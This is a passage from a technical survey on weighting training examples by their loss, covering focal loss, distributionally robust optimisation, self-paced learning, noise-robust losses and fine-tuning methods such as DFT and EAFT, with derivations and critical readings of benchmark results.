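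Lin and colleagues trained a detector this way, called RetinaNet, and it reached an average precision of 39.1 on COCO, the standard detection benchmark, higher than any earlier single model. They note that other losses of a similar shape work equally well. They also had to start the network with a probability of about 0.01 for "object", because a new network normally gives both labels probability 0.5, and the loss from the frequent class can then make early training unstable.

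### Exponential weights from a worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) derives the weights instead of choosing a formula for them. It minimises the worst weighted loss over a set of allowed weightings. If every weighting is allowed, the worst one puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss, and training minimises the maximum loss. A common way to soften this is to charge for departing from equal weights. The KL divergence of the weights from uniform,

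Σᵢ wᵢ ln(n wᵢ)

is 0 for equal weights and ln n when one example has all the weight. With a price τ > 0 on this divergence, the worst weighting is the one that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σᵢ wᵢ ln(n wᵢ)

subject to the weights summing to one. Introduce a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero:

ℓᵢ − τ ln(n wᵢ) − τ − λ = 0

Everything here except ℓᵢ and wᵢ is the same for all examples, so ln wᵢ equals ℓᵢ/τ plus a constant. Scaling the weights to sum to one gives

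wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

The expression is concave in the weights, so this is its maximum. A large τ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a small τ concentrates them on the highest losses. Putting these weights back into the expression leaves

τ ln( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) )

Li, Beirami and colleagues reached the same objective by another route and called it tilted ERM, with a tilt t that corresponds to 1/τ. As t approaches 0, the objective becomes the average loss, and as t grows, it approaches the maximum loss. A negative t gives high-loss examples less weight. The gradient of the tilted objective is Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ with the exponential weights above, so training on it is weighted gradient descent with weights that change at every step.

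With squared loss, ERM gives θ = 2 for the five measurements from the first section, four of 0 and one of 10. Tilts of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give 2.44, 4.01 and 4.87. As the tilt increases, θ approaches 5, which makes the largest error as small as possible but fits the four measurements of 0 poorly.

Li, Beirami and colleagues tested tilted ERM on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, with up to 99.5% of the training images from one class. With a tilt of 50, it did as well as or better than focal loss and two other reweighting methods. Unlike one of those methods, tilted ERM doesn't need a balanced validation set or three gradient calculations per update.

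There is also a statistical argument for DRO that applies even if rare cases matter no more than others. The average training loss estimates the true risk less reliably when individual losses vary widely, and the likely error is proportional to √(variance/n). Kumar and colleagues cite proofs that, when the allowed weightings are within a divergence of order 1/n from uniform, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus a term of this form. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore penalises a model with very uneven losses, even if its average loss is low. The argument covers only small departures from equal weights, and the penalty shrinks as data accumulate, so the argument is strongest for small or highly variable datasets.

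Exponential weights have no upper bound. Under log loss with τ = 1, exp(ℓ) is 1/p. In the running example, each of the ten hard examples gets a weight of 10 and each of the others about 1.01 before scaling, which raises the ten's share of the summed gradient to 90% and lowers the effective sample size to about 600. Adding one example with p = 0.0001, perhaps one with the wrong label, lowers the effective sample size of the whole dataset to 1.2, because that example's weight is 10,000, or 90% of the total. Focal loss with γ = 2 never multiplies the gradient of the log loss by more than about 1.22, so it cannot make one example dominate in this way.

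### Re-weighted gradient descent

The method of Kumar and colleagues, re-weighted gradient descent, applies exponential weights within each batch and caps them. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, minimising the average of exp(ℓ/τ) gives the same solution as minimising the tilted objective. That average is a plain sum over examples, so a random batch can estimate its gradient without any record of the other examples' losses. At each step the algorithm computes the losses in the batch, gives each example the weight

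wᵢ = exp( min(ℓᵢ, c) / (c + 1) )

and moves along the weighted gradient. Computing the weights adds almost nothing to the cost of a step. The clipping level c is the only new setting to tune.

This scheme changes the weights much less than its derivation suggests. With c = 1, the exponent lies between 0 and ½, so no example can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another. Even with a very large c, the ratio stays below e, about 2.72. In the running example, the hard examples' share of the summed gradient rises from 48% to 60%.

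The gains are modest too. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, re-weighted gradient descent raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 78.44% to 79.11%, a gain of 0.67 points, although the abstract gives 1.01%. Two other methods for the same DRO objective, tilted ERM and ABSGD, which do not clip the weights, scored 78.03% and 77.12%, below plain ERM. Removing the clipping from re-weighted gradient descent lowered its accuracy by about a point, which is more than the whole gain.

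When Kumar and colleagues reweighted examples while fine-tuning the language model BERT on seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the average score rose from 80.11 to 82.05 and six tasks improved. But in BERT's pretraining, accuracy on masked words barely changed, from 71.31% to 71.35%.

The results for rare classes and difficult tasks are more relevant to the complaint about averages. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, accuracy rose from 38.35% to 41.47%. When the ratio was only 10, the gain was about half as large. In an experiment on learning new alphabets from one example per character, average accuracy on the worst tenth of the tasks rose from 84.33% to 86.61%. Average accuracy over all tasks also rose, from 91.28% to 93.01%, so the weaker tasks did not improve at the expense of the others.

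Using a chi-squared divergence instead gives weights of ℓ + c, and a reversed KL divergence gives 1/(c − ℓ), which grows much faster as the loss approaches c. Both improved on ERM in these experiments, but the exponential weights did best, and Kumar and colleagues say that current theory does not explain why. Kumar and Suggala (2023) caution in a later blog post, *Re-weighted gradient descent via distributionally robust optimization*, that clipping copes with benign outliers but is not the best defence against many systematic errors.

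### Sampling hard examples more often

A training run can also give an example more influence by drawing it more often. If it draws example i with probability qᵢ and uses the gradient unchanged, the expected step follows Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ, which is reweighting with wᵢ = qᵢ. Lin and colleagues observe that competing detectors did this implicitly, by filling batches with, for instance, one object location for every three background ones. Drawing a group twice as often and doubling its weight produce the same expected gradient. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Data Schedule* that the noise differs, because more frequent sampling estimates the group's gradient from more examples.

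Importance sampling for variance reduction looks similar but has a different purpose. It draws hard examples more often and then divides each gradient by n qᵢ. The expected step is

Σᵢ qᵢ · gᵢ / (n qᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ

which is the ERM step, whatever the probabilities. Only the noise changes. The expected squared length of a one-example step is (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²/qᵢ, and it is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the length of the gradient.

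Suppose the gradients in the running example have length 0.9 for the ten hard examples and 0.01 for the rest. With the best sampling probabilities, a hard example is picked 48% of the time instead of 1%. After the division, every step has the same length, 0.0189, and the expected squared length is 23 times smaller than under uniform sampling. Training may therefore need fewer steps, but it still moves toward the same solution, so this doesn't address the concern that ERM neglects rare cases.

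Leaving out the division changes the objective. Cheng, Li and Bian (2025), in *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling*, analyse gradient descent with weights proportional to the losses to motivate a method that samples examples according to a smoothed record of their losses. Since ℓᵢ gᵢ is the gradient of ½ℓᵢ², weighting by the loss is gradient descent on the average squared loss. Their analysis assumes that some parameters bring every loss to zero, so the two objectives have the same minimum and reweighting can only affect how fast training reaches it. They report saving up to nearly 45% of training time without reducing performance, mostly because the method computes gradients for fewer examples.

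### A convergence theorem with a cap on the weights

*Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger et al., 2025) makes the most detailed case for loss-based weights in language-model training. Pretraining usually passes over each text once, so methods that track an example's loss over many passes are of little use. Sow and colleagues instead compute weights from the losses in the current batch, which training requires anyway.

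Their theorem concerns gradient descent on n examples under three conditions. Each loss is convex in the parameters, a single θ* minimises all the losses at once, and no weight exceeds 2/n, twice the uniform weight. After T steps, the average loss at the mean of the parameters visited exceeds its minimum by at most

C ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / T + (1/T) Σₜ δₜ

where C is a constant and

δₜ = Σᵢ (1/n − wᵢ) (ℓᵢ(θₜ) − ℓᵢ(θ*))

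With equal weights, δₜ is zero and the bound is the standard one for gradient descent. Suppose two examples have losses 1 and 3 above their minimum, and weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Then δₜ = 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.5, which tightens the bound. Swapping the weights makes δₜ +0.5 and loosens it. The weights are capped because larger ones would require smaller steps, and the cap rules out the extreme weightings that DRO can produce. Sow and colleagues prove a similar result for random batches with momentum.

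The theorem is weaker support than it may seem. A tighter upper bound does not prove that training is faster, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge about a similar bound of their own. The theorem's conditions also do not hold for language models, because their losses are not convex and no single set of parameters minimises the loss on every text. Finally, δₜ depends on how far each loss is above its minimum, while the practical rules use the loss itself. They can therefore give a large weight to a page of random digits, which has a high loss even when the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

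Sow and colleagues tested three weighting rules. Each rescales an example's loss to a number h between −1 and 1, turns h into a score s, and makes the example's weight proportional to exp(s/r). The temperature r starts high, which keeps the weights almost equal early on, and then drops.

| Rule | Score s | Relative weight at the lowest, middle and highest loss (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LinUpper | min(h + 1, 1) | 1, 2.72, 2.72 |
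| Quadratic | 1 − h² | 1, 2.72, 1 |
| Extremes | \|h\| | 2.72, 1, 2.72 |

LinUpper treats all examples above the midpoint alike, so it is better described as giving easy examples less weight than as favouring the hardest. Its weights are close to those that optimise the bound with a KL penalty, which have the exponential form derived above plus the cap. Without the penalty, the optimal weights discard half of the data. LinUpper does not automatically satisfy the cap. At r = 2, the setting for the largest model, no weight can exceed 1.65 times the uniform weight. At r = 0.4, the setting for the small models, one example can have 12 times the weight of another, and whether the cap holds depends on the losses in the batch.

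The next table shows the methods applied to the running example of 990 easy and ten hard examples. For focal loss, the weight is the factor by which it multiplies the gradient of the log loss.

| Method | Weight of a hard example relative to an easy one | Hard examples' share of the summed gradient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 48% | 1,000 |
| Re-weighted gradient descent, c = 1 | 1.64 | 60% | 996 |
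| LinUpper, r = 2 | 1.65 | 60% | 996 |
| Exponential weights, τ = 1 | 9.9 | 90% | 602 |
| Inverse class frequency, if the ten are the rare class | 99 | 98.9% | 40 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 4,095 | 99.97% | 10.5 |

Methods described as emphasising hard examples differ by a factor of more than 2,000 in how strongly they do so. The two designed for general use, re-weighted gradient descent and LinUpper, keep almost all of the effective sample size. Focal loss was designed for a problem with tens of thousands of easy background locations per image, where training can ignore nearly all of them.

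### Results in language-model pretraining

Sow and colleagues first trained three small GPT-2-style models on text from seven sources. They then trained two larger Llama-style models on web text, one with 1.4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens and one with 7 billion parameters on about 175 billion tokens.

| Model and measure | Equal weights | LinUpper | Quadratic | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
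| 124M, mean log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| 210M, mean log perplexity | 3.15 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| 300M, mean log perplexity | 3.13 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.21 |
| 300M, mean accuracy on 4 tasks | 39.4% | 40.9% | 39.3% | 39.8% |
| 1.4B, mean accuracy on 19 tasks | 46.56% | 47.55% | – | – |
| 7B, mean accuracy on 19 tasks | 49.79% | 51.14% | – | – |

Only LinUpper beat equal weights on log perplexity, the average loss on held-out text. Quadratic, which also gives less weight to the highest losses, did worse than equal weights on this measure at every size, so the high-loss examples in this curated text were worth keeping. Weighting them even more heavily did not help. With uncapped exponential weights from DRO, the 300M model averaged between 35.7% and 40.3%, depending on the strength of the penalty. LinUpper also added 0.5 to 0.7 points when Sow and colleagues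 combined it with two methods that reweight whole sources of text.

The improvement in perplexity varied by source. In the 300M model, log perplexity fell from 4.27 to 4.20 on C4, a collection of web pages, and from 4.02 to 3.96 on books, but it rose from 1.66 to 1.72 on code from GitHub. Code had the lowest loss of the seven sources, and its perplexity rose at all three model sizes. One effect of LinUpper, therefore, is to shift learning from predictable kinds of text to unpredictable ones.

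The per-task scores in Sow and colleagues' appendix do not support their conclusion that the benefits of reweighting are larger in larger models. About three quarters of the 7B model's total gain over 19 tasks comes from SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The baseline scored 49.9% on SST-2, about chance, and LinUpper scored 69.4%. The average gain on the other 18 tasks is 0.34 points. In the 1.4B model, LinUpper lowered the SST-2 score from 66.9% to 59.4%, but the average gain on the other 18 tasks is 1.46 points. LinUpper still improved 14 of the 19 tasks at 7B and 11 at 1.4B, so it probably has a small benefit.

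A similar caution applies to an experiment in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used DRO with a KL penalty to weight whole domains of text during continued pretraining of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87%, against 48.91% with DoReMi, an established method for weighting domains. About two thirds of the difference came from one task, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where accuracy was 7.25 points higher. Cao and colleagues present the experiment as a preliminary exploration, and because DoReMi also reweights domains, the experiment does not compare DRO with ERM.

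The largest gains come from a study in which the rarer examples had the lower loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge text for every token of mathematics. They kept the data fixed and changed only the loss weights. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose, from 31.40 to 32.27. Increasing the weight further improved the mathematics score up to a point, but eventually lowered the knowledge score.

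To avoid searching for the right weight, Li, Zhang and colleagues then introduced an automatic rule that gives high-loss domains less weight, making each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss. In the same setting, training with this rule gave scores of 39.80 on GSM8K and 32.24 on MMLU. With 240 billion tokens and code added to the mixture, it beat equal weights by 17.06 points on GSM8K and by 0.83 to 9.00 points on four other benchmarks, in single runs. The rule favoured mathematics because mathematics had the lower loss. Its final weight was 2.41 times that of knowledge text, which implies that the loss on knowledge text was nearly six times as high. A rule that gave more weight to the higher-loss domain would have taken weight away from mathematics, the rare domain.

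## The case for giving high-loss examples less weight

The automatic rule of Li, Zhang and colleagues gave high-loss domains less weight, and other researchers recommend the same for single examples and tokens. They point out that the log loss already gives the most influence to whatever the model assigns the lowest probability, which includes wrong labels and arbitrary wording as well as things worth learning. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, note that a low probability can mean either that the model is uncertain and the example is informative, or that the model strongly favours a sound alternative and the example may be noisy. The log loss treats both cases alike, so researchers who hold this view want training to reduce the influence of high-loss examples, not increase it.

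Most of the recent work concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a language model on example answers by minimising the average log loss of their tokens. A question usually has many good answers, but a training example shows only one. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a training answer that uses the word "essentially" where the model puts most of its probability on "basically". The loss on that word is high even though neither the model nor the text is wrong.

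### Self-paced learning

An early version of the idea only postponed the hard examples. In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, worked on models with hidden variables, such as the position of a car in a photograph whose label says only "car". Training such models often gets stuck in a poor solution. Their method gives each example a switch vᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and chooses the switches and the parameters together to minimise

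Σᵢ vᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − (1/K) Σᵢ vᵢ

plus a penalty on the parameters. For fixed θ, example i contributes vᵢ(ℓᵢ − 1/K). The best choice is therefore vᵢ = 1 if the loss is below 1/K, and vᵢ = 0 if it is above. Training alternates between setting the switches and updating θ, and K shrinks by a factor of 1.3 each round, so the threshold rises until every example is in.

In the running example, the 990 easy examples have a loss of 0.01 and the ten hard ones a loss of 2.3. A threshold of 1 leaves out the ten hard examples, which return once the threshold passes 2.3. The last rounds are ordinary training on all the data, so the method affects which solution training reaches but not the final objective. The method was tested on grouping noun phrases that refer to the same thing, where it reached a significantly better objective value than the standard algorithm in 11 of 40 experiments and a significantly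 worse one in one. It was also tested on predicting which DNA sequences bind to a protein. For one protein, where the standard algorithm had got stuck, it cut the test error from 35.4% to 30.8%. For the other four, the error changed by 0.6 points or less.

A fixed threshold makes the damping permanent. With the best switches put back in, the objective becomes, up to a constant,

Σᵢ min(ℓᵢ, 1/K)

A capped loss is the ordinary loss with a ceiling, so an example whose ordinary loss is above the ceiling contributes no gradient. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) connect self-paced learning with non-convex penalties, which include capped losses.

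### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A different loss function can do the same work as a weight. The mean absolute error (MAE) for a classifier, 1 − p, has a useful property: summed over all N possible labels, it always comes to N − 1, whatever the model predicts. Suppose that a share η of the labels is wrong and that every wrong label is equally likely. Write L_k for the loss that the model would have if the label were k, and C for the constant sum. If the true label is y, the expected loss is

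(1 − η) L_y + η/(N − 1) · (C − L_y) = (1 − ηN/(N − 1)) L_y + a constant

As long as η is below (N − 1)/N, the noise only rescales and shifts the loss on the true label, so the same model minimises the noisy and clean losses. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry set out the theory for classifiers in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The log loss lacks this guarantee because its sum over the labels grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero.

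A loss is called symmetric if its sum over the labels is constant. According to *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023), one way to make a positive loss symmetric is to divide it by that sum. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* gives a general recipe for making non-symmetric losses symmetric.

The proof concerns the best possible model and doesn't show that training will find it. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. MAE reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while the log loss reached 39.9% after seven. With 100 classes, a new network gives the correct label a probability p of about 0.01. MAE's gradient on the correct logit is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is 25 times as large for an example that has reached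 p = 0.5 as for one still at 0.01. That probably explains much of the failure, since the classes the network learns first leave the others with little influence on training.

Their compromise, generalised cross-entropy (GCE), is

L_q = (1 − p^q) / q

The gradient of the generalized cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the log loss multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. The loss becomes the log loss as q approaches 0 and MAE at q = 1. Zhang and Sabuncu mostly used q = 0.7. They also tested a truncated version that ignores examples with p below 0.5, which they liken to self-paced learning. Training starts with all the examples, because truncating from the start would discard nearly all of them. The table gives test accuracy with 40% label noise.

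| Dataset and noise | Log loss | MAE | GCE | Truncated GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, confusion of similar classes | 80.1% | 45.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% |

GCE did clearly better than the log loss under uniform noise, but worse in the test where the researchers relabelled trucks as cars and swapped the labels of cats and dogs. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network becomes confident of the wrong label when the confused classes look alike. If so, a weight based on p lets the mislabelled examples keep their influence. On clean labels, stronger damping (a larger q) slowed training and lowered accuracy.

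### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at a very similar weighting for language models from another direction. They wanted to know why SFT often generalises less well than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards on its own answers. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y for question x, and y* for the answer in the training data. The SFT gradient, −∇ ln π(y*|x), is equal to

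−E_{y∼π} [ (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) · ∇ ln π(y|x) ]

where the average runs over answers sampled from the model, and 1[y = y*] is 1 if the sample matches the training answer and 0 otherwise. The equality holds because the model produces y* with probability π(y*|x), which cancels the division. In reinforcement learning the gradient has the same form, with the reward in place of the fraction. SFT therefore looks like reinforcement learning with a reward for an exact match, multiplied by a factor 1/π. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for oversized updates on unlikely answers and for overfitting to them.

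Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies by the probability again. They apply it to each token separately, which gives the loss

−Σₜ sg(pₜ) ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the t-th token of the training answer, and sg is a stop-gradient, which treats the quantity inside it as a constant when the gradient is taken. For one token, the gradient is

−p · (1/p) ∇p = −∇p

Wu and colleagues point out that DFT's gradient is the gradient of the loss −p. Adding 1 to that loss leaves the gradient unchanged, so DFT is equivalent to applying the classifier's absolute error, 1 − p, to each token, which is also GCE with q = 1. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be −p ln p. Its derivative with respect to p is −(1 + ln p), which is positive for p below 0.37, so training would make unlikely tokens in the training answers even less likely.

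The table shows how hard a token pulls on its own logit.

| p of the token | Log loss | GCE, q = 0.7 | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under DFT, a token with a probability of 0.01 pulls no harder than one with 0.99, and tokens in the middle pull hardest. In the running example, the 990 easy examples pull with a total of 9.8 and the ten hard ones with 0.9. The hard examples' share of the total pull falls from 48% to 8%, compared with a fall to 15% under GCE. The effective sample size is still 992, and would be even if the ten were the only examples of a rare class.

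Wu and colleagues contrast DFT with focal loss, which gives high-loss examples relatively more weight. They argue that underfitting was the main problem when focal loss appeared, whereas for language models "overfitting and memorization now dominate".

Their derivation explains less than it seems to. Li, He and colleagues observe that the factor 1/π cancels against the sampling probability and does not make the gradient on the logits unbounded. By the earlier bound, that gradient never exceeds √2 in length, so DFT is not needed to stop it from exploding. The argument from reinforcement learning also supports a different method from DFT, whose benefit comes from damping single tokens. With a reward of 1 for an exact match, the expected reward is π(y*|x), and its gradient is weighted by the probability of the whole answer. Wu and colleagues tried this weighting, and it left the model slightly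 worse than before training. A whole answer has a tiny probability (7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 200 tokens at 0.9 each), so hardly any gradient remains.

### How much DFT improves on SFT

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, then measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
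|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.66 points, and SFT improved it by 2.09. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered this model's score from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08. DFT did better than SFT at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried. DFT also helped with code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SFT lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7. On factual questions, however, Wu and colleagues found that DFT did worse than SFT.

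They suggest that DFT works by not fitting noise. After training, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "let", which fits the idea that DFT skips arbitrary wording. Another of their experiments suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer the training questions and kept only the correct answers, about 140,000, so the text contained no wrong results and no wording from outside the model. Training on this text with the ordinary log loss still gave an average score of only 23.97, compared with 35.43 for DFT.

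Sharper predictions are a likely reason for DFT's gains. DFT further raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, a feedback loop that *PriFT* (2026) illustrates. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that in the limit all probability goes to the most common next token in the data. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A model that rarely produces anything but its most probable token makes fewer slips when sampled this way, even if it has learned no new mathematics.

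### Anchors and thresholds

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep DFT's weight but hold the model close to its starting point. They apply the inequality u ≥ 1 + ln u, with u as the probability of the training answer, to show that SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward for an exact match. They prove that DFT's bound is tighter whenever the training answers have unequal probabilities. But the bound loosens during training, because the model drifts from its starting point and learns from fewer and fewer answers. Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) therefore adds a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, on the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the current ones.

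The anchor helped most where DFT was weakest. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, starting from an average accuracy of 31.4%. SFT raised accuracy to 33.4%, DFT lowered it to 29.2%, and ASFT raised it to 42.0%. SFT with a KL penalty reached only 31.0%, so the anchor was not enough without the weights. With 100,000 questions, ASFT's lead over DFT shrank to 1.9 points. In mathematics, ASFT led DFT by about 3.7 points with 100,000 examples, but DFT was very slightly ahead with 30,000.

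*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) weights a token by its probability p if p is below a threshold τ, and gives it a weight of 1 otherwise. Unlikely tokens are therefore treated as in DFT and the rest as in SFT. The weight jumps at the threshold. If τ were 0.3, a token just below it would pull with a force of about 0.21, and a token just above it with about 0.7.

Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) also changes the data. It uses eight answers per question: one from the dataset, three from a larger model and four from the model being trained. It scores each answer by its reward relative to the group's average, so below-average answers count negatively. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gan and colleagues' reported scores for six benchmarks average 54.9 for GFT, 49.7 for DFT, 46.8 for SFT and 43.6 for ASFT. Since GFT changes two things at once, its lead is little evidence of the threshold's effect alone.

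The same experiments make DFT's advantage look smaller. Gan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both test on AMC23 and Minerva Math. DFT's scores on these benchmarks are similar in both papers, but SFT's are much higher in the later one, which shrinks DFT's average lead from 13.6 points to 2.5. The model's scores before fine-tuning are also higher in the later paper on both benchmarks, so the evaluation settings probably differ. A large part of DFT's reported advantage may therefore depend on how researchers prompt and test the model.

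### Entropy as a second signal

When a token has a low p, the model may have put nearly all the probability on one other token or spread it over many. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, distinguish these cases by the entropy of the prediction, which is low in the first and high in the second. They call a token a "confident conflict" if both its probability and the entropy are low, and they attribute forgetting, the loss of general abilities during fine-tuning, to such tokens. When they left out the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% on both measures, the forgetting nearly disappeared.

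Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) replaces this cut-off with a smooth weight equal to the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens divided by its maximum, ln 20. Diao and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and general tasks.

| Model and test | Before training | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
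| Qwen3-4B, general | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B, general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

EAFT kept nearly all of SFT's gain in mathematics and lost 1.0 to 3.9 points on the general tasks, compared with 3.2 to 6.0 for SFT. DFT improved less than SFT in mathematics here and, on two of the three models, lost more on the general tasks.

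Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradients, which they say are very large for confident conflicts and smaller when the model is uncertain. But for a given probability p of the target token, the length of the gradient on the logits varies by at most 41%. The gradient's direction is a more plausible cause, because a confident conflict pushes down a single token that the model has learned to predict strongly, while an uncertain prediction spreads the push over many tokens.

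EAFT also doesn't lower the weight of every high-loss example. It gives little weight to confident predictions, whether right or wrong. In the two-class running example, entropy is 5.8 times as high at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.99, so EAFT would raise the share of the ten hard examples from 48% to 84%.

Yu and colleagues object that weighting by entropy alone favours filler. A word like "umm" could come almost anywhere, so the entropy is high and so is the weight. When they inserted noise tokens into training text, 55% of them landed in the top tenth of tokens ranked by an entropy-based signal. Their own method, RankTuner, sorts the vocabulary by probability and compares the training token's rank with the expected rank of a token sampled from the model. The weight rises when the training token ranks worse than expected. With this signal, 26% of the noise tokens landed in the top tenth.

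RankTuner and EAFT treat the most important case differently. Two tokens can both have a probability of 0.05, but the model may give the remaining 0.95 to a single alternative for one token and spread it evenly over 19 alternatives for the other.

| Where the other 0.95 goes | SFT | DFT | EAFT | RankTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alternative | 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.26 |
| Nineteen alternatives | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | About 1 |

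Diao and colleagues attribute the confident disagreement to a harmful label, while Yu and colleagues attribute it to a critical mistake by the model, such as a wrong final answer. Probability and entropy cannot show which explanation is right for a given token, because both are computed from the model that may be wrong.

### Weights that cannot change sign

SFT, DFT and EAFT all give tokens weights of zero or more, and Li, He and colleagues argue that this limits what these methods can repair. A gradient step on a token raises its logit and lowers all the others. The weight w only scales that step, so a smaller w shortens it and w = 0 cancels it, but neither reverses it. A lower weight on a faulty token can therefore make the model learn a harmful pattern more slowly or not at all, but it can't undo what the model has already learned from that token.

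Li, He and colleagues limit their claim to one token's direct effect on its own logits. Tokens share parameters, so a step on one token can still reverse what the model learned from another. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) adds the related criticism that a weight sets how strongly the model imitates a token, but not which other tokens should get the remaining probability.

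Negative weights would remove the limit, and GFT already gives them to below-average answers. *RIFT* (2026) also extends SFT with negative rewards, which lower the probability of bad answers, and treats stability as the central difficulty. Stability is difficult because a negative weight makes training lower ln p, which has no minimum. The gradient on the logit grows towards its maximum size as p approaches zero, so the updates don't fade on their own.

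Li, He and colleagues correct the model after SFT. Their method, SCALE, first trains a small set of added parameters with ordinary SFT, then freezes all the model's parameters. It then learns a multiplier λ for the added parameters' contribution at each token and in each part of the network. A λ between 0 and 1 weakens the contribution, a negative λ reverses it, and a λ above 1 strengthens it. SCALE learns these multipliers by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions, without using the correct tokens as targets.

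On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SCALE averaged 37.84 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.81 for DFT, 15.47 for SFT and 14.40 for EAFT. This comparison somewhat overstates SCALE's advantage, because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for λ and reported the one that scored best on the same benchmarks. About 39% of the multipliers were negative while the model was solving problems, and setting those to zero lowered the average from 37.05 to 20.10. Negative multipliers don't always help, though. In one test on code with the 7B model, setting them to zero raised the score from 49.80 to 52.64.

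In another experiment, they kept the ability to reverse an update by allowing negative multipliers, but trained the multipliers on the ordinary log loss. The average was only 16.17, so most of SCALE's gain depends on making the predictions sharper, which DFT also does.

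## The case for computing weights from a target distribution or held-out data

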